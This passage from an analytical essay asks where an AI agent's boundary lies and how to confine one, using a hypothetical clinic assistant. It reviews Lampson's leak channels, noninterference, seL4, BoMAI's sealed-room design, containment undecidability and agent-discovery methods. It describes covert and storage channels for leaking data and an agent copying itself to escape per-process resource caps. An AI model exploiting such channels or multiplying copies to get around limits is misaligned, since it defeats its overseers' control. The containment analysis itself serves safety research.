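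Each frame is better for some purposes. If the assistant gives bad advice, an engineer using the supplier's frame can put the same text into the model again and see whether the fault lies in the model or in a mistaken note. But the engineer can't use that frame to predict next month's advice without a separate account of what will be in the file by then. The clinic's frame accounts for the file, and the manager can also see from it that correcting the notes is an easy way to change the advice.

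The supplier's frame, which places the notes file outside the agent, is stricter about patients' details. The clinic's frame is stricter about processor time, because all runs share one allowance of ten hours, whereas in the supplier's frame each run gets its own ten hours.

The clinic could sensibly use the supplier's frame for privacy and its own for processor time. But if the supplier were free to switch frames, it could treat the notes file as part of the agent when the clinic complained about names in it, and treat each run as a separate agent when the clinic complained about processor time. To prevent this, the clinic would have to state in each rule which frame applies before anything went wrong.

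## The view that confinement needs only a designed perimeter

If confinement is a constraint on a running program, as Lampson held, the clinic might avoid choosing a frame by enclosing everything that any reasonable frame would include. Similarly, a hospital that isolates an infectious patient doesn't have to decide whether the bacteria in the patient's gut are part of the patient, because both are in the same room and the staff control what leaves it.

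The case for this view is an argument from influence:

1. A confinement rule forbids certain effects on the outside.
2. Things inside a perimeter can affect the outside only through something that crosses it.
3. Whether something crosses depends on what causes what, not on which of the things inside belong to the agent.
4. So if a perimeter encloses everything that might belong to the agent, and its designers control every crossing, the rule holds wherever the agent really ends.

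Suppose the clinic forbids patients' names from leaving the supplier's server. Clark and Chalmers might count the notes file as part of the assistant, while Adams and Aizawa would say the assistant is only coupled to it. On either view the file is on the server, and the rule is broken only if a name leaves the server.

The argument is valid, and it makes most of the dispute about the notes file irrelevant to confinement. But the two conditions in the fourth step are hard to meet together, because a wider perimeter encloses more candidates but makes it harder to control everything that crosses it.

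### The person who reads the output

The buyer might also be part of the agent, since they carry out the assistant's advice. If the perimeter includes the buyer, someone has to control everything that crosses it through the buyer's orders, phone calls and conversations at home. Even if the clinic could do this, the same question would apply to the clerk who processes the order and the driver who delivers the refrigerator. A perimeter around everyone the assistant influences has no obvious stopping point, and widening it leaves fewer people outside for it to protect.

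The clinic needs a reason to draw a narrower perimeter that leaves the buyer out. It could say that the buyer isn't part of the agent, but then it would need a theory of where agents end, which the perimeter was supposed to make unnecessary. Trust, as used in Lampson's note, is a better reason. Under his transitivity rule, if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine it too. Trusting a program here means believing that it won't leak the data or help a confined program leak it. The clinic has no more reason to trust the second copy of the model than the first, so the second copy goes inside the perimeter, whether or not the two are one agent.

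The rule is harder to apply to the buyer. An honest buyer won't knowingly help the assistant leak anything, but a buyer who forwards the assistant's recommendation to a shop also forwards whatever else it contains. The clinic therefore has to trust the buyer's judgement as well as their honesty. A manager can assess that judgement by looking at the buyer's training and workload, which is easier than finding out where an agent's boundary lies.

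The answer can change over time, though. A buyer who checks every recommendation in January may be approving them unread by June. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, that unquestioning reliance would also make the assistant part of the buyer's mind. So as the buyer stops checking, the clinic's reason for leaving the buyer outside the perimeter weakens, and the case for treating the buyer and the assistant as one system grows stronger.

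### Lampson's three kinds of channel

Besides leaking the customer's data, the program in Lampson's problem can harm the customer by giving wrong results. Lampson set that danger aside. He thought it had no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and he noted that wrong results at least give the customer evidence. A leak usually leaves no sign. For the clinic, the evidence might be a refrigerator of spoiled vaccines, so wrong results matter at least as much as leaks.

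He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels consist of any storage that the confined program can write to and an unconfined program can read, immediately or later.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the program's owner has to see.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how busy the program makes the computer.

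Lampson first requires that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Otherwise it could hold one customer's data until the program's owner called it. Forbidding the program to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he considered this rule impractical.

For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the caller decides what goes into them. Customers would work out their own bills, for example, as they do with purchase orders. The seller publishes its prices, the customer calculates the total, and the seller can refuse the order. For covert channels, the system software has to make the program's effects match what the caller specified, for example by slowing the program down. This can be expensive, so a customer who can accept a small leak might prefer to limit how much information the channel can carry.

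Because of the memory requirement, the clinic needs to know who else will start the assistant with the same notes file. If no one else does, the clinic's information stays with the clinic. But if the supplier's engineers or another clinic later start a session with the file, the information can reach them even though the file never left the server.

Lampson thought that designers had to list every channel and block each one, but he doubted that they could rigorously find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, he concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. To hide timing, each program would have to see a clock that depended only on its own activity. It was unclear whether this was possible,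 because users can also sense time outside the system.

### Noninterference

The argument from influence requires an exact definition of "no influence". Goguen and Meseguer (1982) gave one in *Security Policies and Security Models* and called it noninterference. They describe a system as a machine that receives commands from users, changes its state, and shows each user some output. A user can be a person or a program.

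Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let $\mathrm{out}_u(w)$ be what user $u$ sees after the sequence. Let $w_{-G}$ be the same sequence with every command from the group $G$ deleted. Then $G$ does not interfere with another group $H$ if, for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $H$,

$$\mathrm{out}_u(w) = \mathrm{out}_u(w_{-G})$$

The definition requires that outsiders see the same thing whether or not the confined users do anything. It doesn't mention agents, minds or parts.

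Suppose the assistant shares a disk with the supplier's other customers. It saves a note, and another customer then checks how much space is left. If that customer sees 499 megabytes but would have seen 500 without the note, the assistant has interfered with them, even though nobody has read the note. The supplier could prevent this interference by giving each customer a fixed share of the disk.

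Unlike Critch's measures of leakage in bits, noninterference covers every possible sequence of commands, so a program that reveals a secret only on receiving a certain phrase violates it, however unlikely the phrase is. But a program either satisfies noninterference or fails it, and one visible difference in one sequence is enough to fail.

Complete noninterference with the buyer would make the assistant useless, because the buyer would see no advice. Goguen and Meseguer also define a weaker policy, channel control, under which one group may affect another only through a specified set of commands. The clinic could allow only the command "send a message to the buyer". Everything else the assistant does would have to leave the buyer's screen unchanged.

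Like Critch's measure of exfiltration, that policy allows a message to include a patient's name. To prevent this, the clinic could treat the entry of patients' records as the confined activity and require the messages to be the same whether or not the records are entered. But then the assistant couldn't recommend a larger refrigerator after learning from the records that the clinic has 900 patients. Someone would have to enter the total separately, as information the assistant may use.

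Noninterference therefore leaves much for people to decide. Goguen and Meseguer say their systems can include manual components, so we could model the buyer as a user who watches the screen or as part of the system. They describe four stages: finding out what a community needs, stating those needs formally, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. Only the proof is purely mathematical. They also assume the model's outputs include all the information the system gives its users, and don't try to describe what users learn in other ways.

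Influence can be hard to define, too. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, calls the proper treatment of causal factors in such models "very tricky" and argues that it requires counting programs themselves as inputs. This might matter for the clinic's assistant. If the supplier puts a patient's name in the assistant's permanent instructions, deleting users' commands doesn't remove it, so the assistant could show the name to everyone without violating the equation.

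### What the seL4 proof covers

In *seL4* (2013), Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for working software. seL4 is a microkernel, a small program at the core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. It can divide a computer into partitions, each with its own programs and memory, and allow information to flow only between specified partitions. The proof applies to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and another program, Isabelle/HOL, checked every step.

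Murray and colleagues assumed that all the software running on the kernel was malicious and cooperating to break the rules. Their attacker knows the code and configuration of the whole system and lacks only the contents of the other partitions. Their theorem is the best evidence for the perimeter view because it requires no knowledge of the confined software or its goals. A partition can contain an entire Linux system, and the proof applies whether that system runs no agents, one or several.

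The proof covers one step at a time. After each step, a partition's contents may depend only on three things: its previous contents, the schedule for sharing the processor, and the contents of the running partition, if the policy allows that partition to send to it. If this holds for every possible step, it holds for every sequence of steps.

The work took about 51 person-months. It relied on an earlier proof, which had taken about 25 person-years, that the C code implements the kernel's specification. It also uncovered channels that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. One involved how the kernel deletes objects that partitions share. The team dealt with it by requiring a certain initial configuration and proving that this was enough.

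The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The compiler, the hardware, 450 lines of assembly code and the start-up code all work correctly.
- Somebody has configured the partitions correctly.
- No device can read or write memory directly, without going through the processor.
- The kernel handles no interrupts except those from its timer.

The proof also leaves out fine-grained timing. *Time Protection* (2018) cites seL4 as evidence that designers can eliminate storage channels completely, but distinguishes these from timing channels, which require the communicating parties to share a notion of time. Murray and colleagues think that designers can't fully eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and can at best reduce how much information the channels carry.

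A proof of this kind covers only the channels in its model. Murray and colleagues illustrate this with a processor that has extra registers, small stores of data that the kernel neither reads nor clears. The theorem could still hold for the model, which lacks these registers, while the real machine leaked. Similarly, a proof based on the wiring diagram of Thompson's evolved circuit would have missed the influence of its unconnected cells.

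Murray and colleagues say that new attacks defeat published security proofs when the reasoning is wrong, when the assumptions are unrealistic, or when the property is weaker than people thought. Machine checking nearly eliminates errors in reasoning. It doesn't help with unrealistic assumptions or weak properties, though an engineer can see what to inspect when the assumptions are stated precisely. An engineer inspecting the clinic's system would soon find that the proof is for a computer with one processor, while the servers that run large language models usually have many, along with accelerator chips that access memory directly.

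### A sealed room and a reason to stay in it

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) propose a perimeter that includes the person who reads the output. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

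The room only delays BoMAI's influence, because the operator eventually walks out and may act on what they read. Cohen and colleagues therefore add an argument about incentives:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves.
3. By then, the episode's rewards are already settled.
4. So it gains nothing from affecting the outside world in one way rather than another.

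Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI receives a reward of 0.8 per step. If the operator stays for the whole episode, the total is 8. If the operator leaves after six steps, the total is 4.8, whatever happens outside. BoMAI therefore has an incentive to keep the operator in the room rather than send them out on an errand.

Lampson required a confined program to be memoryless, but BoMAI learns from all its previous episodes. The design limits BoMAI's objective rather than its memory, so the argument, unlike the seL4 proof, depends on what is inside the perimeter. If BoMAI's objective included rewards from later episodes, it might benefit from influencing what the operator did after leaving.

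The argument also requires BoMAI to believe that outside events can't change its reward, and experience alone may not teach it this. Suppose BoMAI considers two models of the world. In one, its reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, its reward is the number the computer's memory eventually holds, which somebody could alter later. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen.

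Cohen and colleagues address this by making BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024. They hope that tracking outside events that could affect the reward takes more memory than treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

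They prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI will eventually settle permanently on models in which it has no reason to influence the outside. They assume that the room does not leak and that nobody tampers with the computer. They also assume that the true description of the world is among those BoMAI considers (Prior Support), and that any sufficiently accurate model that gives BoMAI a reason to influence the outside needs more memory than the true one (Space Requirements).

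The evidence for the Space Requirements assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. They present this only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption. The theorem describes the limit as the number of episodes grows, so it guarantees nothing about any particular episode. Their claims about BoMAI's early behaviour are informal. Nobody could run BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

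Even if all the assumptions hold, the operator can carry a bad answer out of the room. BoMAI's reward depends on whether the operator finds an answer convincing, so it rewards correctness only as far as the operator can recognize it. Cohen and colleagues don't regard this as a dangerous failure, because people could discover the error and ask better questions next time. That is reasonable if the errors are small enough to recover from, but an AI that is indifferent to the outside world also has no incentive to avoid harming it by accident. If the clinic's buyer sat in such a room, they would have to score the assistant's advice before the refrigerator arrived, so the score couldn't reflect whether the vaccines stayed cold.

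The design still leaves some question about who belongs to the agent. During some episodes, a second person, the mentor, chooses BoMAI's actions so that it can learn from them. Cohen and colleagues describe the mentor as part of BoMAI, but their diagrams and proofs treat the operator as part of BoMAI's surroundings. The mentor's location is what matters for the perimeter, because a mentor outside the room would need a line of communication into it, which would be another crossing to control.

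### What undecidability rules out

Some computer scientists think that mathematics rules out perfect containment. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. They argue that no algorithm can do this for every program.

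Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can always give the right answer. Alfonseca and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Suppose we had a perfect harm checker that worked on every program.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then does something harmful.
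3. Running $T$ by itself harms nobody, so the new program causes harm exactly when $T$ stops.
4. The harm checker would therefore tell us whether $T$ stops.
5. No procedure can do that for every $T$ and $I$, so there is no perfect harm checker.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that it can run any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex.

The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must let every harmless program act and stop every harmful one. A perimeter doesn't have to tell them apart. A sealed box with no outputs stops harmless programs from acting too, so it fails the proof's definition of containment even though it lets nothing out. The proof itself relies on isolation in its third step, where Alfonseca and colleagues say that running $T$ can't harm anyone because a Turing machine, the idealised computer in the proof,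 is isolated from the external world. Anyone who accepts that step accepts that a computation can be harmless because of where it runs, even if nobody can predict what it will do.

In 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. It points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers can prove things about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers needn't build an AI that runs arbitrary programs. This is less convincing for present-day agents, many of which write and run their own code. The seL4 proof is a better answer because it places almost no restriction on the confined software. It proves a property of one particular kernel that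 holds for every program running on it.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote, there is no such number. To certify the program as safe from its code alone, a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture. A designer could avoid the need for a proof by running the program on a computer with no connection to the safe.

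Pérez-Acle proves that watching a program can catch any forbidden action, but that no set of checkable rules can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. Confidentiality is harder to check because a checker can't always confirm even a leak. If two runs with different secrets have produced the same output so far, and one is no longer producing any, that run may have stopped or may just be slow. A time limit makes every question answerable, but on some programs a checker that is always right has to run for nearly the whole limit.

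A gatekeeper can still use a cautious list that contains everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse. For instance, it could admit only programs with no instruction that can open the safe. This would exclude some harmless programs, including any that contain the instruction but never run it. Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty couldn't work under such restrictions. This is a serious objection about usefulness, because a perimeter simple enough to verify may be too restrictive for the work people want the system to do.

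Undecidability does matter if the designer wants a perfect filter on a permitted channel. Suppose the assistant may send the buyer spreadsheets containing programs, and the clinic wants to block exactly those that would ever delete a patient's record. No filter can do this for all possible programs. The clinic could instead block every spreadsheet that contains a program, or run all the programs on a machine with no access to the records.

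Testing can't replace a proof here. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, explain that one successful attack proves a system unsafe, but no finite number of failed attacks proves it safe. They apply this to the July 2026 isolation failure among OpenAI's agents, whose environment the company had tested beforehand. They also warn that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk into places such as the proof's definitions and assumptions. For the clinic, the proof might assume that only the permitted programs can read the notes file.

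### A perimeter for the clinic's assistant

Using these ideas, the clinic and its supplier could design a perimeter without agreeing on where the assistant ends:

| Part or channel | Arrangement | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies of the model and the notes file | One partition, on a machine that no other customer uses | Renting the whole machine |
| Search tool | Searches stored copies of pages that the clinic chose in advance | No unexpected finds |
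| Supplier's bill | A fixed monthly fee | Paying the same in quiet months |
| Messages to the buyer | The only output, on a standard form | The form can still carry bad advice |
| Buyer | Outside, with time to check each recommendation | Checking may become careless |

The search arrangement is a version of Lampson's masking. If the system downloads the same pages every night regardless of what the assistant has been doing, the websites' operators can learn nothing about the assistant's work from the downloads. Because the fee is fixed, the bill reveals nothing about that work either.

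The table is the same whether or not the notes file is part of the assistant's mind. But the clinic needs a complete list of the things that might be part of the assistant or used by it. Suppose the supplier's software sends each request to a language model on another company's servers. The partition would then contain the notes file and a small program, while the model that reads the patients' names would be outside it. To find this out, the clinic has to ask the supplier where the model runs, but it doesn't need a theory of agency.

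## Whether an agent's boundary can be found by observation or experiment

The clinic can ask its supplier where the model runs, but the supplier might not know, or might give whichever answer suits it. Foresight Institute's *Gunnar Zarncke*, a profile of the AI alignment researcher, describes his project to find agents directly in complex systems, so that regulators needn't rely on what designers tell them.

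Developers usually stipulate an agent's boundary. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of language models, counts all the software that handles a model's text as environment, so the clinic's notes file would be outside the agent. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) would place the file inside, because the agent can modify it. The assistant's logs are compatible with both definitions, whereas a discovered boundary would have to come from the data.

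### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. It assumes that a few hidden variables summarise the whole system: $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the boundary and $z$ for the object. Apart from constants and noise, they change from one step to the next like this:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} s' \\ b' \\ z' \end{pmatrix} =
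\begin{pmatrix} A_{ss} & A_{sb} & 0 \\ A_{bs} & A_{bb} & A_{bz} \\ 0 & A_{zb} & A_{zz} \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} s \\ b \\ z \end{pmatrix}
$$

Because of the two zeros, the object and the environment can affect each other only through the boundary. At each moment, each element has a label that determines whether its measurements depend on $s$, $b$ or $z$. Labels can change, but an element can't go from environment to object without first being part of the boundary.

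The data contain neither the labels nor the hidden variables, so the algorithm estimates the labels from its current estimate of the hidden variables, re-estimates the hidden variables from the labels, adjusts the rules of change to fit, and repeats. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each of four simulated systems and kept the result that scored best on a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

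Newton's cradle is a row of hanging balls. When a ball swings in at one end, it knocks a ball out at the other. An older method, which looked for a fixed blanket among the forces, always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. The boundary contained balls only briefly, during collisions, and was otherwise empty. In the next most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, and the balls swinging on either side were the object and the environment.

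On the burning fuse, the best solution labelled the reaction zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. When one flame died out, its object label disappeared too. Some runs instead labelled the burned section behind the flame as the object, but scored lower.

The Lorenz attractor is the path of a single point that circles in one region for a while, then switches unpredictably to another. The algorithm labeled the point "object" in the left region, "environment" in the right region and "boundary" between them. Beck and Ramstead suggest we could see this as one object changing its identity.

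In the last simulation, a soup of particles organised itself into something like a cell. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. The algorithm therefore classified the membrane as a different object when it grew rotating arms.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm can follow a boundary through changing material, but weaker evidence that the boundaries exist independently of the model. Beck and Ramstead built the two zeros into the model, so the algorithm describes any data as an object and an environment that don't interact directly, even when the data come from one moving point. There are also two sensible ways to divide the cradle, and both match ways people see it.

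Beck and Ramstead caution that a blanket shows only a possible division, and they say that labels have no "metaphysical significance" beyond their use in prediction and data compression. But the current version of their method doesn't predict reliably. It assumes linear rules, so it treats more complicated behaviour as noise, and without new data its labels soon become pure guesses.

### Searching unlabelled recordings

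In December 2025, Zarncke described a program for recordings in which nobody has said which variables belong together. Its data came from a simulation of several simple machines in a shared environment. The program works as follows:

1. Set aside variables that show too little activity.
2. Sort the rest into clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket.
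4. If the test fails, try again with fewer clusters.
5. Divide each cluster that passes into inputs, outputs and internal variables.

The test allows for small leaks. Suppose we know a cluster's inputs, outputs and internal variables now. The next state of its interior should then tell us almost nothing more about the next state of the outside:

$$
I(\text{inside}_{t+1};\ \text{outside}_{t+1} \mid \text{inside}_t, \text{inputs}_t, \text{outputs}_t) \le \varepsilon
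$$

The designer chooses $\varepsilon$, the amount of leftover mutual information to tolerate.

Zarncke found that agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted soon merged into one, because they weren't independent. The clinic's two copies of the model might merge for this reason if they compete for the same processor. The program responds to a failed test by using fewer clusters, so it tends to find larger agents.

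Devices that behaved identically also counted as one agent. Zarncke's example is a set of separate solar panels that respond to the sun in the same way. Two clinics' assistants that always gave the same advice might also look like one agent, although they had no contact with each other. Zarncke came to think this result made sense, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about whose processor time counts.

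Variables that rarely changed were misclassified unless the recording was long. Suppose a line in the notes file matters only when a refrigerator fails, which happens in one request out of 1,000. A recording of 500 requests has a $0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$ chance of containing no failure. The line would then seem unrelated to anything the assistant does, though it might be the most important one in the file.

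Zarncke doubts that the method is ready for systems built on language models. Such a system may be spread over many computers and depend on human operators. If the recording omits something that influences several parts, the program can put the boundaries in the wrong place. The computation required also grows very quickly with the number of variables. Zarncke thinks the problem must be solvable because people learn to recognise agents, but they learn mostly from animals and other people, whose bodies make them easier to recognise.

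### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recommends intervening on a system instead of just watching it. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

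Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, $D$, which affects its position, $X$, which affects whether it gets cheese, $U$:

$$D \to X \to U$$

The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the wrong side one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and if it chooses left, 0.3. If the experimenters make the floor so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four, the two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will choose left. It will also switch if the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left.

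This shows that the mouse adapts, and two more experiments show why. If the experimenters hand out cheese by coin toss, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. If they instead place the mouse at random, regardless of what it chooses, it no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese's location. From results like these, Kenton and colleagues' algorithms classify $D$ as a decision and $U$ as the goal it serves.

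The classification is provably correct under certain assumptions, including that agents respond in the best possible way and that experimenters can change how each variable depends on the others in any way they like. It can also take an enormous amount of work. With 20 yes-or-no variables, the basic procedure can rule out a direct influence between two of them only by trying all $2^{18}$ (262,144) settings of the other 18. More efficient procedures exist, but they have their own drawbacks in speed or extra assumptions.

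Under this test, an agent often includes more than we would expect. A thermostat won't adapt if somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built a different thermostat had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same about most trained programs whose policies no longer change.

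A language model is harder to classify because it can respond to a change that someone describes in its prompt. If the prompt is one of the variables, the model has applied the same rule to different text. If the prompt is not a variable, the model's rule for giving advice has changed, so the model passes the test.

The results also depend on the chosen variables, as in Kenton and colleagues' example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer:

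| Variables in the graph | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, whether the reading is correct | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, whether the reading is correct | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the graph is. Some learning programs have one component that selects actions and another that predicts their rewards. A detailed graph of such a program contains two agents, while a coarser but equally accurate graph contains one. When a person and a robot share one goal, the algorithm wrongly assigns all their decisions to the same agent. It would probably also treat the clinic's model and buyer as one agent if both cared only about keeping the vaccines cold.

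So the test uses experiments to study agency, but researchers must still choose the frame before running it. The test also leaves much of an agent's boundary unspecified. It identifies decisions and goals, and groups decisions that serve the same goal, but doesn't determine whether a memory store is inside the agent that uses it.

Measures of how strongly a system pursues a goal face a related objection. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes one based on how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimising for the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reply that no such measure can be objective. In their example, two mice respond to each other's choices, so the causal graph contains loops and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This would also make the measure hard to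 calculate for the assistant and its buyer, who respond to each other too, but it wouldn't make the measure less objective.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about the detail of goals is more persuasive. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, an assistant that gives good advice about refrigerators might be aiming to keep vaccines cold or to win the buyer's approval. Experiments can distinguish these goals, for instance by giving the assistant a buyer who likes bad advice, but the experimenter has to think of the alternative goal first.

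### A group that one sentence can change

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested whether several copies of a model form a collective or just a set of separate agents. Ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't communicate or see one another's guesses, and didn't know how many others there were.

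Riedl ran 200 groups of agents under each of three sets of instructions: a plain set, one that gave every agent a personality, and one that also told the agents to think about what the others might do. For every three agents in a group, Riedl measured how much information their current guesses jointly gave about the group's next error. After corrections for bias, the typical result was about zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. Riedl concludes that the prompt can turn an aggregate into a collective, although success rates did not differ significantly between conditions.

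If that is right, a wiring diagram can't show whether the clinic's two copies of the model are one agent, because the connections were the same in every condition. But the method works better on many groups than on one. On another of Riedl's measures, only about 3.5 percent of groups gave a significant result individually, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. The evidence was strong only when Riedl combined all the groups, and the clinic has just one assistant. Riedl also decided in advance that there were ten agents, so the study tests how integrated they were and doesn't try to find their boundaries.

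### Experiments on the clinic's assistant

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted to test the notes file. Jia gave language models short scenarios with six permitted responses, and one field in each scenario determined which response was correct. One model chose correctly 99.8 percent of the time with the full scenario and 3.7 percent of the time when that field was removed. When Jia replaced the field with one from a different scenario, another model chose the response that matched the new field about 96 percent of the time.

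The size of the drop isn't surprising, since a model could hardly do well without the information that determines the right answer. Jia doesn't claim to have shown that the models are agents. But the design is useful because it distinguishes a record that controls an action from one that is merely present. The supplier could rerun one request with the notes removed, with an irrelevant line changed, and with another clinic's notes in their place. These reruns would provide the bottom-up half of the mutual manipulability test.

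To add Kenton and colleagues' test, suppose that a shop mixes up two order codes, so that anyone who orders the small refrigerator gets the large one and vice versa. The mistake continues for months, and each evening the assistant learns what arrived. The model starts afresh every morning. We would expect something like this:

| Version of the system | Response to the mix-up |
|---|---|
| Model alone | Recommends the same code as before |
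| Model with a notes file that it can read but not change | Recommends the same code as before |
| Model with its ordinary notes file | Records the mistake and switches codes |
| Model with a buyer who mentions the mistake each morning | Switches codes |

The clinic would learn from the experiment what the assistant's adaptation depends on, but the experiment would not identify a single boundary. If an agent is the smallest group that includes the model and adapts, two equally small groups qualify. One includes the notes file, and the other, in the last row, includes the buyer but not the file.

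It also would not settle every philosophical dispute. Clark and Chalmers would also want to know whether the model treats its notes as reliable. The supplier could test this by planting a false temperature in the file, leaving the correct one on the manufacturer's page, and seeing which one the model uses. Adams and Aizawa could predict all the same results and still deny that the file is part of the agent.

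The disagreement over whether there is a boundary to discover is easier to test. The supplier could give several teams identical copies of the assistant and let them choose their own variables and run any experiments they liked. An accountant's team might start with payments and processor time, and a privacy officer's with messages and file permissions. The teams' answers should converge as they add variables if the assistant has one real boundary, but should continue to depend on what each team set out to explain if the boundary is a choice of description. The examples of Newton's cradle and the thermometer support the second prediction, but both systems are very simple, and nobody seems to have tried this with a complicated one.

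None of these methods is known to have located the boundary of a deployed AI agent. They have succeeded on small simulations, thought experiments and laboratory tasks, where researchers choose the parts and can repeat everything. A deployed assistant may also change while somebody is measuring it. Zarncke worries that an agent might even change in response to the attempt to find it. The clinic's assistant could do so by recording an experiment's strange events in its notes.

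Suppose the model follows a yes-or-no note exactly for the first half of a month, then stops opening the file, so its advice matches the note only half the time. If both answers are equally common, the note carries 1 bit of information about the advice in the first half and none in the second. An analyst who pools the whole month finds that the advice matches the note three times in four, which gives about 0.19 bits, and might conclude that the file had a weak influence throughout. Shorter recordings would reveal the change, but they would be more likely to miss the line that matters only when a refrigerator fails.

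## Whether resource limits survive copying and delegation

If experiments can't settle whether the clinic's two copies of the model are one agent or two, the clinic has to specify whose use counts towards a limit on what "the agent" may use. Suppose it caps use at £100 worth of computing and labour a month. The agent starts three copies of itself to compare refrigerators, writes a simple script that downloads price lists, and hires a human contractor to telephone suppliers.

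By the end of the month, the original has used 60 units, each copy 50 and the script 30, and the contractor has done 80 units of work. We charge that work to the contractor only, because adding the fee to the original's spending would count it twice. The total is 320 units. Whether anyone has broken the rule depends on what the cap applies to:

| The cap applies to each | Use that counts | Result | Most that all six could use |
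|---|---|---|---|
| Process (running program) | 60, 50, 50, 50 and 30, separately | Within the cap | 500, plus whatever the contractor uses |
| Set of weights | 210 for the original and its copies | 110 over | 100, plus whatever the script and the contractor use |
| Line of descent | 240 for the original and everything it started | 140 over | 100, plus whatever the contractor uses |
| Beneficiary | 320 for everyone working for the clinic | 220 over | 100 |

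A resource cap on each process does little to limit an agent that can copy itself. Suppose the cap is 100 units and each process starts three copies. After five generations there are 364 processes, including the original, and together they can use 36,400 units. The same cap would prevent a single process from doing a job that needs 120 units, although two processes could share the job.

A cap per set of weights stops this multiplication, but it doesn't cover the script, which has no weights. A slightly retrained copy would also get a new allowance because its weights are different. The cap also applies across unrelated customers, so if the supplier runs the same model for 1,000 clinics, they share the 100 units and each gets a tenth of a unit.

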